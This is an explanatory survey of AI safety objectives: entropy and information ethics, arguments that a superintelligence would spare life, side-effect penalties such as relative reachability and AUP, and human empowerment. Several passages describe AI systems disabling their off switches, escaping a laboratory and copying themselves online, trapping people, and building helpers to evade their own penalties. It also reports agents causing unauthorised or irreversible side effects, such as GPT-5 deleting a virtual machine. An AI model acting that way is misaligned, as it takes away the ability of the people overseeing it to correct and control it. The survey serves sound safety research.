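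Surprise minimisation may also give agents a reason to cooperate. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) argues that social rules can arise from it, and cites an experiment in which surprise minimisation explained people's choices better than maximising expected utility did. A rule such as driving on the same side of the road makes people easier to predict without confining them. The argument uses the neuroscience version of the theory, which includes a bonus, absent from SMiRL, for keeping many states attainable.

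Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots using their method in the same place would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Without safeguards, a robot might also trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would better prevent future uncertainty. In the eight-room building, a robot might leave the person free if it expected them to break down the door when trapped, but it wouldn't have that reason to spare someone who couldn't break it down.

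## Would an AI that values order or future freedom protect life?

Rhinehart and colleagues warned that robots built to remove uncertainty might trap or destroy living things. But other writers argue that an AI that values order, knowledge or open futures would protect life without being told to, because living things are highly ordered, full of information and hard to replace. If they are right, designers could leave ethics out of an AI's objective and people would still be safe. Nobody has tried this with an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, so for now the arguments can only be judged by their premises.

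### The ethics of order

Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the charge in a battery. In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald made saving it a moral rule: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, derives much of ordinary morality from this rule. In Vidal's account, killing is wrong because it destroys an organisation of a trillion cells, and burning a library is wrong because it destroys what a civilisation has learned. The rule doesn't depend on what a living system is made of, so Vidal thinks it holds for animals, extraterrestrials and whatever comes after biology.

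Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, developed a fuller system called thermoethics to govern first contact between civilisations. It gives every living being three duties, in order of priority: to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create. Applied to an AI, the argument would be:

1. An agent ought to keep the total entropy of the universe as low as it can.
2. Living things build order and store information.
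3. Destroying a living thing therefore increases entropy.
4. So the agent ought not to destroy living things.

People might not like other parts of Freitas's system. Freitas holds that more ordered beings have greater rights. Under his "Rule of Submission", every race should willingly submit to the ordering acts of a more ordered race if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. An AI that stored and processed information better than people would outrank them. The duty not to destroy takes priority over this rule, which gives people some protection. But Freitas also judges actions by their effect on the whole universe, so an act that reduces order locally can be ethical if it increases order overall.

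The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "entropy" in another sense, to mean the destruction or corruption of anything that exists, considered as an information object. According to *Metaphysical Foundations for Information Ethics*, entropy is more fundamental than suffering in Floridi's ethics. Vidal lists Floridi's four principles, which are that agents ought not to cause entropy in the world of information, ought to prevent it, ought to remove it, and ought to help information objects flourish. Sending spam breaks the first principle, and correcting a false statement on Wikipedia follows the third.

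An AI that accepted these principles would have the same kind of reason not to kill a person as not to delete a spreadsheet, since both are information objects. Brey (2008) explains that Floridi gives every information object only a minimal right to persist and flourish, which other moral considerations can override. People's safety would therefore depend on those other considerations, which the designers would have to supply.

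### A crystal, a forest and random noise

Thermodynamic entropy is a poor guide to what these writers want to protect. At room temperature, a kilogram of diamond has an entropy of about 200 joules per kelvin, while a kilogram of water has about 3,900. Living things are mostly water, so an agent that wanted low-entropy surroundings would prefer a diamond to an animal of the same weight.

Freitas clearly means something else, because in thermoethics the mission of life is to build as much complexity as possible. But measures of information can fail in the opposite direction, by rating randomness too highly. Recording a thousand coin flips takes 1,000 bits, whereas a short instruction can describe a thousand heads in a row. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that random noise is more complex than a human being on some definitions of complexity,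 so an AI might behave well in training and later try to replace people with noise.

A forest scores higher than both the crystal and the noise only on a measure that rewards something in between. Researchers can write such a measure, but they have to decide which kinds of structure count. Vidal accepts a version of this problem, holding that information depends on someone's goals and that no information is objective. A fact about a distant pair of stars may thrill an astronomer and mean nothing to anyone else. So the designers still have to choose what is valuable, even though a physical measure was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

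### What order costs

The second law of thermodynamics allows entropy to fall in one place only if it rises by at least as much elsewhere. A freezer that turns a kilogram of water at 0°C into ice lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin, but it also releases heat into the kitchen. If it uses four times as much energy as a perfect freezer would, that heat raises the kitchen's entropy by about 1,470 joules per kelvin, so total entropy increases by about 250 joules per kelvin.

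Living things work in much the same way. *The Life Theorem* (Porcino, 2008) defines life as a process that lowers local entropy by turning available energy into heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so in roughly three months they release as much heat as the decay of an adult's body would. Killing someone therefore increases entropy, as the argument from thermoethics claims, but over a few years letting them live increases it more. An agent that took the first premise literally would have a reason to replace living things with something cold and inert.

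Defenders can reply that the complexity life creates justifies the heat. This is reasonable, but an agent that agrees would need energy to create more complexity, and energy is one of the resources that Omohundro and Bostrom expected AIs to compete for. Vidal cites an estimate by the space scientist David Criswell that people in industrial countries each use about 20 kilowatts, while the Sun sends some 81 million gigawatts per person into space, about four trillion times as much. Vidal concludes that it would be ethical to travel to the stars and put their energy to intelligent use, so his rule against waste ends up supporting the acquisition of resources on a vast scale.

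Criswell also calls the biosphere inefficient, with some reason. Plants typically store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, whereas an ordinary solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. An agent trying to waste as little free energy as possible could justify replacing a forest with panels. In the eight-room building, suppose heating and lighting are on in every room the person can enter. The robot would save three quarters of that energy by locking the person in room 1. Ostwald's rule forbids this only if the "best use" of energy includes keeping a person free and comfortable, and the rule doesn't specify whether it does.

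Vidal also objects that destruction sometimes leads to something better, as when a catastrophe about 65 million years ago cleared the way for mammals. One could answer that such events improve the use of energy in the long run, but Vidal admits that it is hard to know during a crisis whether destruction or something better will follow. An AI confident in its own forecasts could use the long-run argument to justify almost any catastrophe.

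People who reason from entropy don't always want to protect humanity, either. *Unpicking Extinction* describes effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours rapid technological progress, as mixing ideas about entropy with enthusiasm for unrestrained capitalism. It finds the movement fairly relaxed about human extinction.

### Living things as stored solutions

Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson (2021) start from future freedom instead of order. They want to make superintelligent AI safe without giving it an explicit theory of ethics, which they think might be intractable and dangerous. Their argument has four steps:

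1. A superintelligent AI will tend to maximise its future freedom of action, as the theory of causal entropic forces predicts.
2. It will have more freedom if it doesn't have to repeat the computation needed to solve a large number of problems.
3. Living systems are good examples of solutions that have already been found.
4. So a safe AI should find living organisms intrinsically valuable.

They would give the AI two top-level goals. One is to build the most sophisticated and widely applicable explanations it can of events in the universe. The other is to choose the course of events that gives it the most information over the long term. "Boundary conditions", based on measurements of the world around it, would constrain how it pursued these goals.

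The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. If organisms matter because they save computation, their value is instrumental and lasts only as long as the savings do. The AI might also get the same savings from a copy. A human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each take up roughly 750 megabytes. An AI could store the genomes of a million species in part of one data centre and use the land those species live on for something else.

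A defender can answer that a genome leaves out most of what makes an organism useful, such as what an animal has learned or how the species in a forest depend on one another. To test how much a record leaves out, researchers could give one AI access to a living ecosystem and another only stored samples and measurements, with the same computing power, and compare how well they solve new biological problems. If the second AI caught up as its records improved, the case for keeping the organisms would weaken.

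Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson consider it almost certain that superintelligent agents will replace these conditions and principles, and claim only that theirs have a better chance than others of leading somewhere safe. If they are right, the conditions would protect life only until the AI replaced them, unless by then it had come to value life for its own reasons. Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson also think that building such agents solely for human benefit is likely to have unexpected and possibly catastrophic results. They would rather give an AI the desire to interact with very advanced forms of intelligence, but a superintelligence might not count people among them.

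### Living things as a source of new patterns

A related argument, circulated on online forums, is meant to apply even to an AI that cares only about paperclips. The argument is that greater intelligence would help the AI with any goal, and that becoming more intelligent means finding new patterns in the world. Simulations can't supply these patterns because they only work out the consequences of what the AI already knows. Life on Earth, and human civilisation in particular, is the richest known source of patterns that the AI didn't create. Once the AI no longer saw people as a threat, it would therefore preserve life and civilisation, and interfere as little as possible to avoid spoiling the data.

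The claim about simulation is too strong. A program that knows the rules of chess already has, in a sense, all the information about the game, but it can still become a far better player by playing against itself. The defender is right that this teaches it nothing about the world outside chess. But an AI could also study stars, oceans or other AIs, so it would need people only if studying them taught it more than any other use of the same resources.

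One commenter asked how likely a happy, undisturbed human society was to be the best possible arrangement of molecules for producing novelty. Forced creative labour, a more compliant engineered species or a well-designed chaotic machine might produce more. The defender replied that interference would contaminate the data, much as text written by one language model contaminates the training of the next. This gives an AI studying undisturbed human behaviour a good reason to leave some people alone. But an AI might also study how people behave under pressure, and it might do so by experimenting on them, since scientists usually answer that kind of question with experiments.

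In another exchange, a defender suggested that humans would remain informative for billions of years because they are an important clue to what aliens might be like. The critic replied that other AIs might be a better clue, and that even an inexhaustible source of information may not be worth the resources it uses.

Elon Musk defended a simpler version when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, saying that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. Astral Codex Ten answers that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might scan everyone, discard the originals and run simulations. It might also want to know the position of every atom in the solar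 system, which could be easiest if the solar system were empty.

The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is equally sceptical. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that a superintelligence could learn about the world without anything like human curiosity, and that if it did value fascination, it would probably have better options than people. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the same site, says that happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Like Musk's argument, both replies depend on a guess about what a superintelligence could build instead.

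The eight-room example gives the idea more support. If designers reward the robot for the information it gets from seeing where a randomly wandering person goes, it does best by giving the person a key, which is the worst option for a surprise-minimising robot. The result changes if the robot values only what it can learn, because random wandering has no pattern to discover and a person with regular habits soon has nothing left to teach it. The robot might then learn more by locking a door to see what the person does.

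Defenders also point to human behaviour. As people have become more powerful, they have sterilised Mars probes to avoid contaminating the planet and protected isolated islanders from contact. But they have also destroyed much complex habitat, and much of the concern for the islanders is moral rather than scientific. One defender proposed a more direct test, which would look for signs that AI models prefer complexity. Researchers would need to use models without instructions to protect life and check whether the preference held when preserving something complex got in the way of the task.

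Even if the argument works, it does little to limit power-seeking. In the scenario its defender describes, the AI escapes from its laboratory and copies itself across the internet. Once its survival is secure, it leaves people alone but keeps observing them as it spreads through the rest of the universe.

### Keeping people just in case

An AI that saw no use for people might still keep them in case a use turned up. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) collects reasons of this kind for preserving humanity and addresses them to a future AI. Chakrabarti (2025) updates the appeal in *Epistle to the Successor* and hopes it will be included in AI training data. *Unpicking Extinction* argues that people have reason to delay extinction because it can't be undone. An AI that wanted to keep its options open might reason the same way.

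An agent should keep people for this reason if

$$pB > C + qL,$$

where $p$ is the probability that they turn out to be useful, $B$ is the benefit if they do, $C$ is the cost of keeping them, $q$ is the probability that they cause serious trouble and $L$ is the resulting loss. For an AI that could use all of the Sun's energy, $C$ might be very small, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of it. Suppose $B$ is a year of the Sun's output. A one-in-a-million chance of getting it would then be worth about 2,000 times as much as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in that year.

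By the same calculation, an AI would do better without people if there were also a two-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival AI that deprived it of a year of sunlight. An AI could also keep a small population in captivity to get the benefit without the danger. The argument is also weaker before an AI can reach space, because the energy and materials people depend on are then a much larger share of what it could use.

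Some defenders compare people to bees, which humans could harm but have a reason to protect because they pollinate crops. The comparison shows that a powerful species can need a weaker one, but also that it may protect the weaker one only for its usefulness, as beekeepers look after hives for what they produce. A. Nobody, who otherwise expects AI to wipe out humanity, sees one realistic chance of survival, in which the AI keeps people as caretakers and a last line of defence, and they would have to be competent and available for this but not necessarily free.

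A commenter on the original appeal worried that such arguments might exchange a risk of extinction for a risk of great suffering, because they give an AI a reason to keep people alive but not to make their lives worth living. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that survival depends on AIs having at least a little concern for humanity, even if sparing people takes very few resources. It compares this to the concern humans would probably feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If that is right, a little concern, rather than the value of optionality, would keep people alive, and they might still never regain control of their future.

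### Would a vulnerable AI learn to care?

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case that self-interest could grow into concern for others. The argument concerns an agent that can be damaged and can die permanently. To survive for long, it needs to maximise its empowerment over long periods, and other agents can increase or reduce its future options. Restricting those agents might give it more options for a while, but where agents depend on one another, cooperation usually gives all of them more options. Since the agent doesn't fully control even its own body, it may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

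They also expect such an agent to avoid drastic actions, because it would have learned from experience that some changes can't be undone. But this caution would protect the agent's own future options, and the extinction of a beetle it never expected to need would hardly affect those options.

The available evidence suggests that designers need to do more to make agents care about others. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which two agents each had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. Being able to observe a partner's condition was not enough to make an agent help, and agents helped only when the researchers had made the partner's needs part of their own drive.

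*Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment* (Spizzirri, 2025) proposes that AIs and people should become steadily more predictable to one another. Spizzirri expects agents that model each other's inner states to start cooperating without any reward for it. These experiments don't refute that prediction, because observing a partner is different from modelling its goals and beliefs. Spizzirri plans to test the idea with agents that grow up in Minecraft, and warns that an AI could also use a good model of people to manipulate them.

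Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being switched off, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also propose simulations in which agents' sensors wear out and their strength depends on stored energy, to see when the agents cooperate. The most informative version would vary how much an agent needs its partner, and test whether it still protects a partner that can neither help nor harm it, because people might one day have little to offer an AI.

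### A cap on physical entropy

Physical entropy might be more useful as a limit on an AI than as its goal. The forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* addresses Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything disruptive along the way. The post suggests requiring that the surrounding region's rate of entropy production stay within a fixed margin of what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Covering the Earth in factories would break this limit, whatever the AI's reason.

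A commenter objected that small differences grow quickly in a chaotic world, so nobody can calculate exactly what would have happened otherwise. The author replied that a reasonable approximation would be enough. This seems fair, because the total heat a city gives off is much easier to predict than the movements of everyone in it.

The proposal also relies on a stated conjecture that useful work produces far less entropy than an existential disaster would. This is plausible for disasters that involve huge industrial projects, but an engineered virus could spread using very little energy. The measure doesn't track what people care about, either. A margin wide enough to let a robot switch on a 3-kilowatt kettle would also allow 30 people to die, because together they give off about 3 kilowatts of heat while alive. It would also allow the robot to lock someone in a room, which takes far less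 energy than boiling the kettle.

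## Penalties on changing what can still be reached

A limit on lost options ought to apply when an agent locks a door, unlike a limit on physical entropy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed a limit of this kind in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, starting from two cases. An agent that has to cross a room as fast as possible may break a vase on the shortest path, although walking round it takes only slightly longer. An agent that has to make an omelette can't avoid breaking eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also stop the agent from making the omelette.

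Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new state $s_{t+1}$ departs from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. A suitable weight makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the reward for saving a few seconds, while keeping the penalty for breaking the eggs smaller than the reward for the omelette.

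### Measuring the change

The penalty could simply depend on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But an agent that has broken one vase can't get back, so breaking a hundred more would cost it nothing extra. Relative reachability solves this by considering every state $s$. If the agent is now in state $x$, the baseline state is $b$ and there are $n$ states in all, the measure is

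$$d(x;b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\max\big(0,\;R(b;s)-R(x;s)\big).$$

The reachability of state $s$ from state $x$, written $R(x;s)$, is $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps in the fastest route and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. It is 0 if the agent can never reach $s$ from $x$. The penalty is the average fall in reachability across all states. It grows with each broken vase because each one makes more states unreachable.

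In one test, a box blocked the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one left it where the agent could move it again. An agent without a penalty took the short route, and so did an agent penalized for being unable to return to the baseline, because pushing the box either way left it on the wrong side of the box to return. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

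Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extend the idea from states to goals. They expect designers to get an agent's reward wrong at first and correct it later, which is no use if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the correct reward is, but an action that makes it harder to achieve probably makes many other goals harder too. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

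$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal optimally. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight. The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

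In a small world with a crate, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

### Compared with what?

Both formulas need a baseline. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step.

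Krakovna and colleagues compared these penalties using simple learning agents in tiny grids, where a score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry person. The agent had to reach a goal square, and touching the dish didn't help it get there faster. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone, scoring 0.8. With a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or AUP's measure, it took the dish off the belt and scored 0. This baseline doesn't distinguish changes the agent causes from changes people cause, so the agent would have been penalised if the person had eaten the sushi, which is irreversible.

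The inaction baseline solves that problem but creates another. In a second world, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that was about to break it. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, it collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so each further step with an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline.

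With the stepwise baseline, agents did neither of these things, because each action incurs a penalty only once. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. A vase is still intact just after the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen if the agent did nothing after its last action with what would have happened if it had skipped that action too.

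*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a LessWrong post, describes a conflict that remains when an agent should undo what it has done. For example, a robot that opens a window to let out smoke should close it before rain comes in. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the expected rain damage when it opens the window, and closing it later does not cancel that penalty. The inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to close the window, but for the same reason it makes the agent put the vase back on the belt.

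Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent then isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such an agent might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Designers could choose a better default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

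*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible. The method gives the agent no reason to interfere with changes that others make, but the paper leaves extending this result to worlds with chance events for future work. Designers still have to decide which future tasks to include.

### Penalising losses or all change

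Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent can become more capable by avoiding shutdown. If an agent expects somebody to shut it down unless it disables its off switch, disabling the switch improves its prospects on nearly every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone does nothing to discourage it.

The researchers tested this and other choices in five small worlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points if it caused a particular side effect, but it never saw the 2-point deduction. The side effects, one per world, were trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67.

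| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability (losses only, inaction baseline) | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
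| AUP, stepwise baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, their agents also disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered all change. With the starting-state baseline, their agents left the switch alone, unlike the agent in the table, so the starting-state result seems to depend on the details.

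Passing the off-switch test also required looking ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249 points, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The agent that passed instead compared disabling the switch and then waiting with only waiting, by the end of which it would already be off. A version of AUP that didn't look ahead in this way disabled the switch.

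### The eight rooms

In the eight-room example, let each room be an auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the robot can reach it and 0 if it can't. The table gives the average change across the eight rooms, compared with leaving things alone.

| The robot's action | Penalty on losses | Penalty on all change |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Leave things alone | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Take the master key | 0 | 6/8 |
| (c) Give the person a key of their own | 1/8 | 1/8 |
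| (d) Lock everything | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Only the penalty on all change gives the robot a reason not to take the master key. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for using the key to deliver a parcel to room 5, or 0.9 if it waits for someone to open the door. It takes the key under a penalty on losses, however large the penalty's weight, but waits under a penalty on all change if the weight is above about 0.13. If nobody is coming to open the door, it takes the key under the penalty on all change whenever the weight is below about 1.33.

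The penalty on all change also discourages the robot from giving power to people. The robot's penalty for giving the person a key is 1/8, the same as for locking everything, because the robot loses access to room 2 either way and the person's rooms don't count.

The stepwise baseline makes it harder to get the key back from the robot. Once the robot has the key, doing nothing means keeping it, so the robot is penalized 6/8 for returning it, whether the penalty covers only losses or all change. With the inaction baseline and a penalty on all change, the robot is penalized 6/8 at every step while it holds the key, so it has a reason to return it.

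A longer list of goals could include the person being in room 3, but this might not protect the person. A robot with the master key could still let them in, so the situation stays reachable, but it now depends on the robot's choice. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, make a similar objection to both relative reachability and AUP. An assistant can reduce the influence of someone's actions while every state remains reachable, and these measures would then show no change. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that both take the agent's perspective instead of measuring what people can do, which their own proposal tries to do.

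The figures in the table also assume that the robot has only one chance to take the key. If the key will still be on its hook tomorrow, the robot can already reach all eight rooms by fetching it first. Taking it now changes almost nothing about which rooms the robot can reach, and looking ahead doesn't help, because the key will still be there after the robot has waited. This is a serious gap in an objective meant to restrain power-seeking, since a very capable agent might be able to take a great deal of power at any time.

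Still, AUP is closely related to the formal work on power. If the auxiliary goals give each room a random value between 0 and 1, taking the key raises the best value the robot can reach per step, on average, from 2/3 to 8/9. This equals the increase in its power as the theorems define it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) combines the two lines of work.

Penalising changes in the agent's empowerment would be simpler, but it would miss some losses. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, empowerment can stay the same when an agent loses access to some states and gains access to others. A robot that could no longer reach rooms 1 and 2 but could now reach rooms 3 and 4 would still have 1 bit of empowerment, whereas relative reachability would penalise the change by 2/8.

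### Tests in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test how a penalty works when small actions have large and unpredictable effects, which is hard to learn from worlds with a few dozen states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell on a grid comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Disturbing one cell can therefore change distant parts of the board. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Green cells don't affect its score, and the safety test is whether it leaves them alone. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new cells at random.

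Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with spawners, this gave the agent a reason to destroy the spawners so that the board would stay as it was. With large penalties, agents tended to do nothing and never completed their tasks.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The game has billions of states, so learning to pursue a reward assigned at random to each one would have taken far too much training. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue it, and the last 3.9 million learning the real task while the weight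 of the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (The schedule differed slightly for two of the tasks.)

The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% as many |
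| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

The simple starting-state penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks without spawners, but its agents earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, they usually earned none. AUP does better here because it hardly penalises changes the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate it could move back.

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that an agent must give up some performance to avoid side effects, and two of these tasks are counterexamples. But in the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels. They also couldn't explain why a single auxiliary goal worked well and larger sets worked worse, when more goals had helped in the gridworlds. No SafeLife task offered the agent anything like a master key or an off switch, so the results are evidence about preventing damage, not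 about restraining power-seeking.

### Helpers that the penalty doesn't count

An agent might get round its penalty by building a helper. Suppose the robot builds a second robot with the same goal of delivering parcels but no penalty, and the second robot takes the master key. The first robot can still reach only rooms 1 and 2, so its own options haven't changed, and it can stand still indefinitely without incurring a penalty, whatever the helper does.

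One reply is that a useful helper would usually change its maker's options. If the second robot obeyed the first, the first could get into every room by asking, and a penalty on all change would count this as a large gain. The trick therefore works only if the helper refuses such requests or deliberately keeps its maker's options as they were. That commitment would restrict the helper too, though it is unclear how much. Designers could instead count the helper's options as the agent's own, but they would need a definition of "helper" that covered both copied software and people the agent had persuaded to help.

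### What the weight costs

If the penalty's weight is too large, the agent stops doing its task. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, which made finishing worth $1-\lambda$, and no agent with a weight $\lambda$ above 1 finished. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious when the final weight was 0.5, and at higher weights they stopped moving.

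Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight and reducing it until the agent becomes useful. This is safe only if the agent finds a harmless way to be useful before a harmful one becomes worthwhile. The parcel robot meets this condition if someone will open the door, because it waits for them at any large weight. If nobody will, it first becomes useful by taking the master key as the weight falls. Some AI safety researchers doubt that a measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful.

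Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically while the agent is working. They replace AUP's auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller language models, that score each possible action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default. After each step, the weight changes according to

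$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a harmless step. It therefore balances when about one step in ten is a violation.

The constraint was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by acting unethically. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, so the constraint did not measurably reduce the reward. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not much more than the 35.0 earned by always choosing the safest action.

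Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. This matters for power-seeking because an agent needs to take permanent control only once. The method also doesn't measure options unless one of the overseers does.

Designers can also replace the weight with a ranking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's task last, after several safety terms that include access to the off switch and a version of AUP, so no reward for the task can make up for a worse result on those terms. Applied strictly, however, this ranking brings back the omelette problem, because an agent with the option of doing nothing would never break an egg that mattered to any auxiliary goal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that ranks the task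 first and has the agent reduce side effects only within a fixed limit on lost performance.

### Side effects in language model agents

These penalties are difficult to apply to today's agents. Krakovna and colleagues calculated how reachable every state is from every other, which takes a million values for a world with only 1,000 states. AUP needs much less calculation. However, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that existing impact measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment, and an agent on the open internet sees only a small part of its environment.

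Developers of language models often use a cruder limit, which keeps a model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version during reinforcement learning but doesn't measure what the model could reach or destroy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes this as a way to constrain capabilities, and notes that it also limits how much value the system can produce.

Language model agents cause side effects. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine while working on a cloud-computing task. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on side effects in these agents has mostly concerned how to evaluate them. One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 frontier models 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs where the agent achieved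 its goal. The risk was highest with ambiguous instructions, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with built-in traps. The test compares an agent's changes with what the user had authorised, so it doesn't need a list of reachable states, but someone has to specify the limits of each task in advance.

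## Making human empowerment the goal: the proposal and its critics

Side-effect penalties such as AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. Another approach applies the empowerment formula to a person's actions instead, so the robot chooses whatever gives that person the most control over later states. In the eight-room example, the person's score is 2 bits if the robot leaves things alone, 0 if it takes the master key, 3 if it gives the person a key and 0 if it locks everything. The robot therefore gives its key away, even though it can then no longer leave room 1.

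### Three measures for three laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect people, obey them and protect itself, in that order. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted robots to behave roughly this way without having to understand the wording of the laws. Even lawyers argue about what counts as "harm", and a robot perceives the world very differently from a person. Salge and Polani therefore propose three measures, each of which is the most information that the actions of a person or robot could carry to the sensors of either.

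| Measure | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First (protect people) |
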